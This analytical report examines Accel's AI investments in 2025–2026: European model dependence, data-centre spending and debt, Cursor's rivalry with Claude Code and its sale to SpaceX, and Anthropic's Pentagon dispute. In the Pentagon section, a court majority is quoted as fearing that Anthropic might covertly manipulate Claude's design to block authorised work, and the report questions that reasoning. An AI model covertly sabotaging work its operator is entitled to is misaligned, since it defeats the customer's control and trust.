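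Botteri's view has support from Calcara (2026), who has no portfolio to promote. In a policy brief for a Brussels university, he argues that Europe should secure access to the most important AI inputs instead of trying to reproduce the whole industry, because value is moving from frontier models to applications. He disagrees with De Rycker about why Europe could win in applications. He thinks strong regulation would be an advantage because it would help make European applications trustworthy.

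The main argument for European models is that a European application company running on an American model depends on both the supplier and the American government for continued access. Foundation Capital's *AI’s winner-take-all era is over* reports that the United States had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's frontier models at the time of writing, and that support for home-grown developers such as France's Mistral and India's Sarvam had revived. Even a short ban could stop a startup's product from working.

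The technology investor Prosus finds that Europe uses large language models twice as much as the United States, but that the leading models are American and Chinese, so European demand enriches foreign companies. Over 75% of European AI funding already goes to specialist applications, so Europe has largely been doing what Botteri recommends while remaining dependent on foreign models.

Hogarth (2024), in *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, points out that a London startup, DeepMind, began the race to build artificial general intelligence in 2010, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Europe evidently had the talent to lead, but it lost the company when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

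Returning to the front would now be extremely expensive for Europe. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reports the venture firm Atomico's total for European startups of every kind, which equals what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised in 2025. Botteri is therefore probably right about matching the leaders. But a European model some months behind the best could still serve as insurance against losing access, and DeepSeek's example suggests that building one is feasible. Such insurance would benefit the whole economy, so venture investors don't count its full value when they calculate their returns.

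### Spending, borrowing and valuations in 2026

Accel has not revised its estimates in public. In May 2026 the 2025 report was still the newest item on Accel's list of research posts, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

Spending has run ahead of Accel's forecast of $4 trillion over five years, an average of $800 billion a year. Galileo Research puts the 2026 capital expenditure of the four biggest spenders at about $725 billion, up 77% in a year. Those four companies nearly reached the average in the first year, although not all of their spending is on AI. Accenture expects AI capital expenditure of $1 trillion in 2027. If it then stayed flat until 2030, the five-year total would be about $4.7 trillion.

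More spending may not add computing capacity. Galileo Research reports waits of over 160 weeks for transformers, the equipment that connects a data centre to the grid. Accenture notes that a buyer with money and connections can move up the queue for chips, but not for power. Accel's argument deals almost entirely with whether companies can afford the data centres, rather than whether they can connect them to the grid.

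Borrowing has grown faster than spending. CreditSights, a credit research firm, counted $93 billion of dollar bonds issued by the five largest hyperscalers in 2025, and thought Oracle and Meta were at risk of a credit downgrade. Accel's cash flow total does not include Oracle. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.

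The Bank's warning shows a weakness in comparing $4 trillion of costs with $5.5 trillion of cash flow. Total cash flow can cover total costs even if particular borrowers fail, and if lenders can't see who owes what to whom, trouble at one company can spread to others. The Bank also said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Six companies make up half of a major index, so many people with ordinary pensions are exposed if those profits fall short.

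The best evidence for Accel's view is that revenue has also grown quickly. Activant Capital, another investor, reported in early 2026 that the annual recurring revenue of AI-native startups had risen from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year. In the even-spending example, the revenue needed rises from about $200 billion in 2026 to about $1 trillion in 2030. The startups' revenue is not directly comparable with these figures, because it excludes what the technology giants earn from AI and double-counts the money that application companies pay to model developers. The 2026 requirement looks achievable if the giants' AI sales are large, but sales would then have to grow about fivefold to meet the 2030 requirement.

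Arun Mathew was more cautious than Botteri about what investors were paying, and told Bloomberg that he saw bubble tendencies in the valuations of foundation-model companies. The interview probably dates from around March 2026, because he said Legora had just raised money, and Accel published its post on that investment on 30 March. Accel owned Anthropic shares by then, so the remark did not help the value of its holdings, although an investor who is still buying also benefits from lower prices.

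Anthropic's own figures since then suggest the opposite. In February 2026 its valuation was about 27 times its yearly rate of sales ($380 billion against $14 billion). In May it was about 20 times ($965 billion against $47 billion), so the shares had become cheaper relative to sales even as the valuation more than doubled. However, a developer that must keep buying more compute can increase its sales very fast without earning back what its investors put in.

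## Agents, coding tools and the Anthropic stake, 2025–2026

Programming is the first field in which agents have become a large business. By early 2026, Accel held shares in the web-hosting company Vercel, the code editor Cursor and Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code competes with Cursor.

Levine, a Vercel board member, interviewed the company's founder, Guillermo Rauch, on Accel's podcast in 2025. The episode summary, *Vercel’s Guillermo Rauch on bold visions for the future delivered incrementally*, lists nine topics. The only one about AI, which took up about four minutes, is how "vibecoding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it) changed the way Rauch tries out software. The summary doesn't give Levine's opinion of AI, so it adds little to his 2023 remark that he had no idea what was going on.

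### Clements on Cursor and Claude Code

Clements, who helps lead Accel's growth fund, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that he had never seen growth like Cursor's in any other company since he began investing (Au Yeung, 2025). Cursor's annualised sales had risen from $100 million to $1 billion that year.

By January 2026 many people online thought Cursor was finished. Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) explain why clearly in *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, although they write for Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in the company. Cursor began as an editor that guessed what a programmer would type next, and it let users switch between models from different developers. With Claude Code, the user describes a task, and the agent reads the code, writes more, runs it and fixes its mistakes. After Anthropic released a much stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025, programmers could leave far more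 of the job to an agent, which made an editor less useful. A choice of models also mattered less once one or two developers had a clear lead, and those developers were willing to subsidise their own coding tools.

Clements answered the critics on 9 March 2026 on Harry Stebbings's podcast, 20VC. 20VC's *Inside Accel's $4BN Growth Investing Machine* (2026) bills him as explaining why the claim that Cursor was dead was "total BS". Briefly's *An Accel VC says the vibe coding market is big enough* reports that he told Business Insider he saw room for both products because AI tools were turning people into software developers who could not have been developers a year earlier, and because each customer was using more. He therefore didn't think many of the coding companies were succeeding "at the expense of the others".

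Sales figures support Clements on growth, but less so on competition. Both products had grown very quickly, but by February 2026 Claude Code, the newer one, had sales running at more than $2.5 billion a year, while Cursor had only recently reached $1 billion. A company can lose much of its share of such a fast-growing market and still report excellent sales, but the loss starts to hurt when growth slows. Clements's view was also convenient for Accel, which owned shares in both Anthropic and Cursor, although owning both meant it had less to lose than Cursor's other investors if Claude Code won.

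He seems to have been right that customers were using more. Wang and colleagues report that early business customers often increased their use more than tenfold in the first year. Businesses supplied almost 80% of Cursor's revenue by the time of its sale, up from less than 20% at the start of 2025. Fortune (2026) put Cursor's reach at 67% of the Fortune 500. But heavier use means bigger bills, and some accounts grew from $1 million to $10 million and then $100 million. A customer paying that much has a strong reason to look for cheaper models.

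### Cursor's own models and its sale to SpaceX

Clements also told 20VC that Cursor was not wrong to build its own models. The commercial case is strong, because when Cursor buys a model from Anthropic, it pays a competitor that can raise the price of an essential part of its product. Cursor also had a large store of useful training data from developers working in its editor. The main objection was that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more compute.

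Cursor released its first coding model, Composer, in October 2025. On 5 January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff they had to build a coding model as good as the world's best. Composer 1.5, released in February, was cheap but still behind the leading models. Composer 2 came out five weeks later, and Wang and colleagues say it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on performance for the price. They say version 2.5, released eight weeks after that, was starting to look competitive on performance alone.

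Cursor built Composer 2 by taking Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and training it much further on coding. This is good evidence for Natarajan's 2023 view that open models would spur innovation, because a small company could build on one without paying for all the original training.

So Clements was probably right about the models, but Cursor still wasn't self-sufficient because it lacked compute. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't, it would owe Cursor $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in compute. Musk confirmed the purchase on 16 June, four days after SpaceX went public. Wang and colleagues call it the largest acquisition ever of a venture-backed startup. By early December SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build, according to DevOps.com.

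The 20VC agenda in March included how much upside was left for someone investing in Cursor at $27 billion, its valuation before it raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. An investment in that round, which Accel co-led, went on to slightly more than double in value. Accel's first purchase, at a valuation of $9.9 billion in June 2025, rose about sixfold in a year. Both figures ignore any dilution from later share issues. SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in its own shares, so Accel's eventual gain also depends on the price of those shares when it sells them.

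The sale was very good for Accel financially, but it weakens the case that application companies can stay independent. Cursor was one of Accel's best examples of a company thriving on other people's models. Within a year of Accel's first investment, it had trained its own and agreed to join a frontier developer. It may also have lost some access to rivals' models. 20VC (2026) listed "Why OpenAI Cut Off Cursor" as a topic for its episode of 3 September. If OpenAI did withdraw its models, Cursor's customers lost part of the choice that had set the product apart.

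Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, estimates that autocomplete raised developers' productivity by 5 to 10% and that agents brought the gain to about 35%. The autocomplete figure is well below the 25 to 30% that Natarajan had heard from technology chiefs. Even with a gain of 35%, it would take about 74 people to do the work of 100, not the 25 to 30 he imagined in his 2023 staffing example.

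Some individual jobs have gone much faster. National Australia Bank scheduled nine months for a software migration and finished it in nine weeks. Another large company went from producing 150,000 lines of code a week to 800,000, but this overwhelmed its code review process. These are showcase customers, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

### Which AI service firms can last

*How to Find Exceptional People, Point Nine's AI Stack, Pricing AI* (Retterath, 2026) summarises a November 2026 post on X in which Anagh Prasad of Accel considered how long an early lead in AI can last. Prasad wrote about AI-native service firms, which sell finished work, such as a client's accounts, and use AI to do much of it. He asked which of them could be worth roughly $3 billion to $5 billion within seven to nine years of raising a seed round (a startup's first large funding) of under $10 million.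 If a $10 million round bought a fifth of a company, the company would start at a value of $50 million, which would have to grow 60- to 100-fold.

Prasad thinks three conditions are almost necessary for such a firm to stay ahead of its rivals. AI must be central to how it delivers the service, its industry must be slow to adopt agents, and AI must not push down the value of the service. The last two conditions protect the firm's profit margin. If accountants charge $100 for a job that costs them $90, a new firm that uses AI to do it for $40 earns $60 a job instead of $10, but only until its rivals buy the same tools and cut prices. Prasad expects every services vendor to become AI-native eventually, so a firm has to use its head start to build a brand, a distribution network and a store of data that competitors can't easily copy.

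These conditions are hard to meet together. An industry that is slow to adopt agents may also be slow to hire a firm that relies on them, and prices are harder to keep up as AI cuts the cost of a service. For accounting, consulting and wealth management, where clients rarely switch, Prasad suggests buying established firms and rebuilding them around an agent platform. The buyer gets clients immediately but needs much more money than a seed round provides.

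Prasad's caution is more persuasive than most investors' optimism because it gives Accel reasons to turn down AI companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope in *Globalscape* that AI revenue will pay for the data centres. If competition forces service firms to pass most of the savings on to customers, the firms will have less to spend on AI.

### Whether a growth fund answers De Rycker's objection

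In her May 2025 interview with Loizos, De Rycker said that foundation models were capital intensive and "don't really look like venture-backed companies". Two months later, Thinking Machines Lab, a model developer founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, named Accel among the investors in its $2 billion first round. By February 2026, Accel had also invested in Anthropic.

Accel's growth fund explains part of this. In a traditional venture investment, a firm pays a small sum for a large share of a young company, as Accel did with Facebook. Its early-stage funds can't do this with a frontier developer. The entire $800 million American fund that Accel raised in August 2026 would have covered less than half of Thinking Machines' first round. *Accel Europe fund hits $800m in a $3.5bn four-fund raise* (Dina, 2026) puts the new India fund at only $550 million. A growth fund can instead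 buy a very small share alongside much larger investors.

The possible gains differ too, because an early-stage investor hopes that one company will repay the whole fund, whereas a growth investor needs solid gains from many. An investment of $200 million, the average that Accel plans for its latest growth fund, would have bought about 0.05% of Anthropic at the February valuation of $380 billion. By May it would have been worth about $470 million. That is an excellent result for three months, but the gain of $270 million is only about 7% of a $4 billion fund. For the investment to return $4 billion, Anthropic's existing shares would have to be worth $7.6 trillion.

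So De Rycker was right that these companies don't look like traditional venture investments, and Accel could still sensibly buy shares in Anthropic. Thinking Machines is harder to explain this way, because it had not released a product when it announced the round at a $12 billion valuation. Accel was taking the risk of an early-stage investment at a late-stage price. Perhaps colleagues disagreed with De Rycker, or the firm changed its mind about how much a new model developer could be worth. No Accel partner appears to have explained the decision publicly.

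### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Accel's stake in Anthropic also exposed it to a political dispute about the limits of military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute began, drawing on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

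On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The designation also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached opposite results under different legal rules. In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

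*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's central argument, that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The worry has some basis, since a developer can change how a model behaves and a customer may not easily notice. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly during contract talks, and the department could have bought from someone else. If a refusal like this counts as evidence that a supplier might sabotage its product, any developer that sets limits on military use risks the same treatment.

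Anthropic then asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude unless the judges rehear the case and decide differently.

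Anthropic's investors were divided from the start over its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune spoke to six of them in early March. *Anthropic's investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026) includes the views of three, none of them from Accel. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's limits but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic by winning it supporters, but thought Amodei had done the right thing either way.

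Fortune warned that the designation could have "devastating consequences" for Anthropic and its investors. That had not happened by May. Anthropic's annualized sales had more than tripled since February, and new investors had valued it at $965 billion. Demand for Claude was growing quickly anyway, so the rise in sales doesn't show that Hable was right about the dispute attracting customers.

Three days after the removal order, 20VC released its interview with Clements. The agenda includes the question of whether he felt "Happier or Sadder to be an Anthropic Investor Post Pentagon Debacle", but not his answer. His answer would show how an Accel partner weighs a developer's safety limits against the business it may lose because of them.

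### Catastrophic risk and American law

That was the only one of the 17 topics on the 20VC agenda about limits on the use of AI. Accel's partners do not appear to have said publicly how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, or what safety tests a frontier model should have to pass before its developer releases it. They also do not appear to have taken a position on the bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI, or commented on the autumn 2026 resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI.

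Partners could easily have made such a remark, since they speak mainly on long podcasts, often without transcripts, and on social media, where a passing comment is hard to find. They may also raise such concerns privately with the companies they invest in. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of whether they think the risks are serious, but it leaves Accel's investors and the founders it backs with no public position to hold the firm to.

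The partners do not appear to have discussed political giving on AI either. Federal campaign filings, which list the employers of larger individual donors, would be a better guide to it than interviews. Andreessen Horowitz has been much more open about its politics. In 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.
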